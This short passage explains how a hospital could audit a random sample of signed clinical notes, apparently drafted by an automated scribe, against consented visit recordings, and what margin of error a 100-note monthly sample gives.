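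A hospital can't expect every doctor to check every draft thoroughly, but it can have reviewers thoroughly check a random sample of signed notes, using visit recordings where patients have agreed to this. If they review 100 notes a month and the true error rate is 10%, their estimate of that rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is too imprecise to compare two good scribes, but it would usually reveal a rise in serious errors from 1% of notes to 10%.
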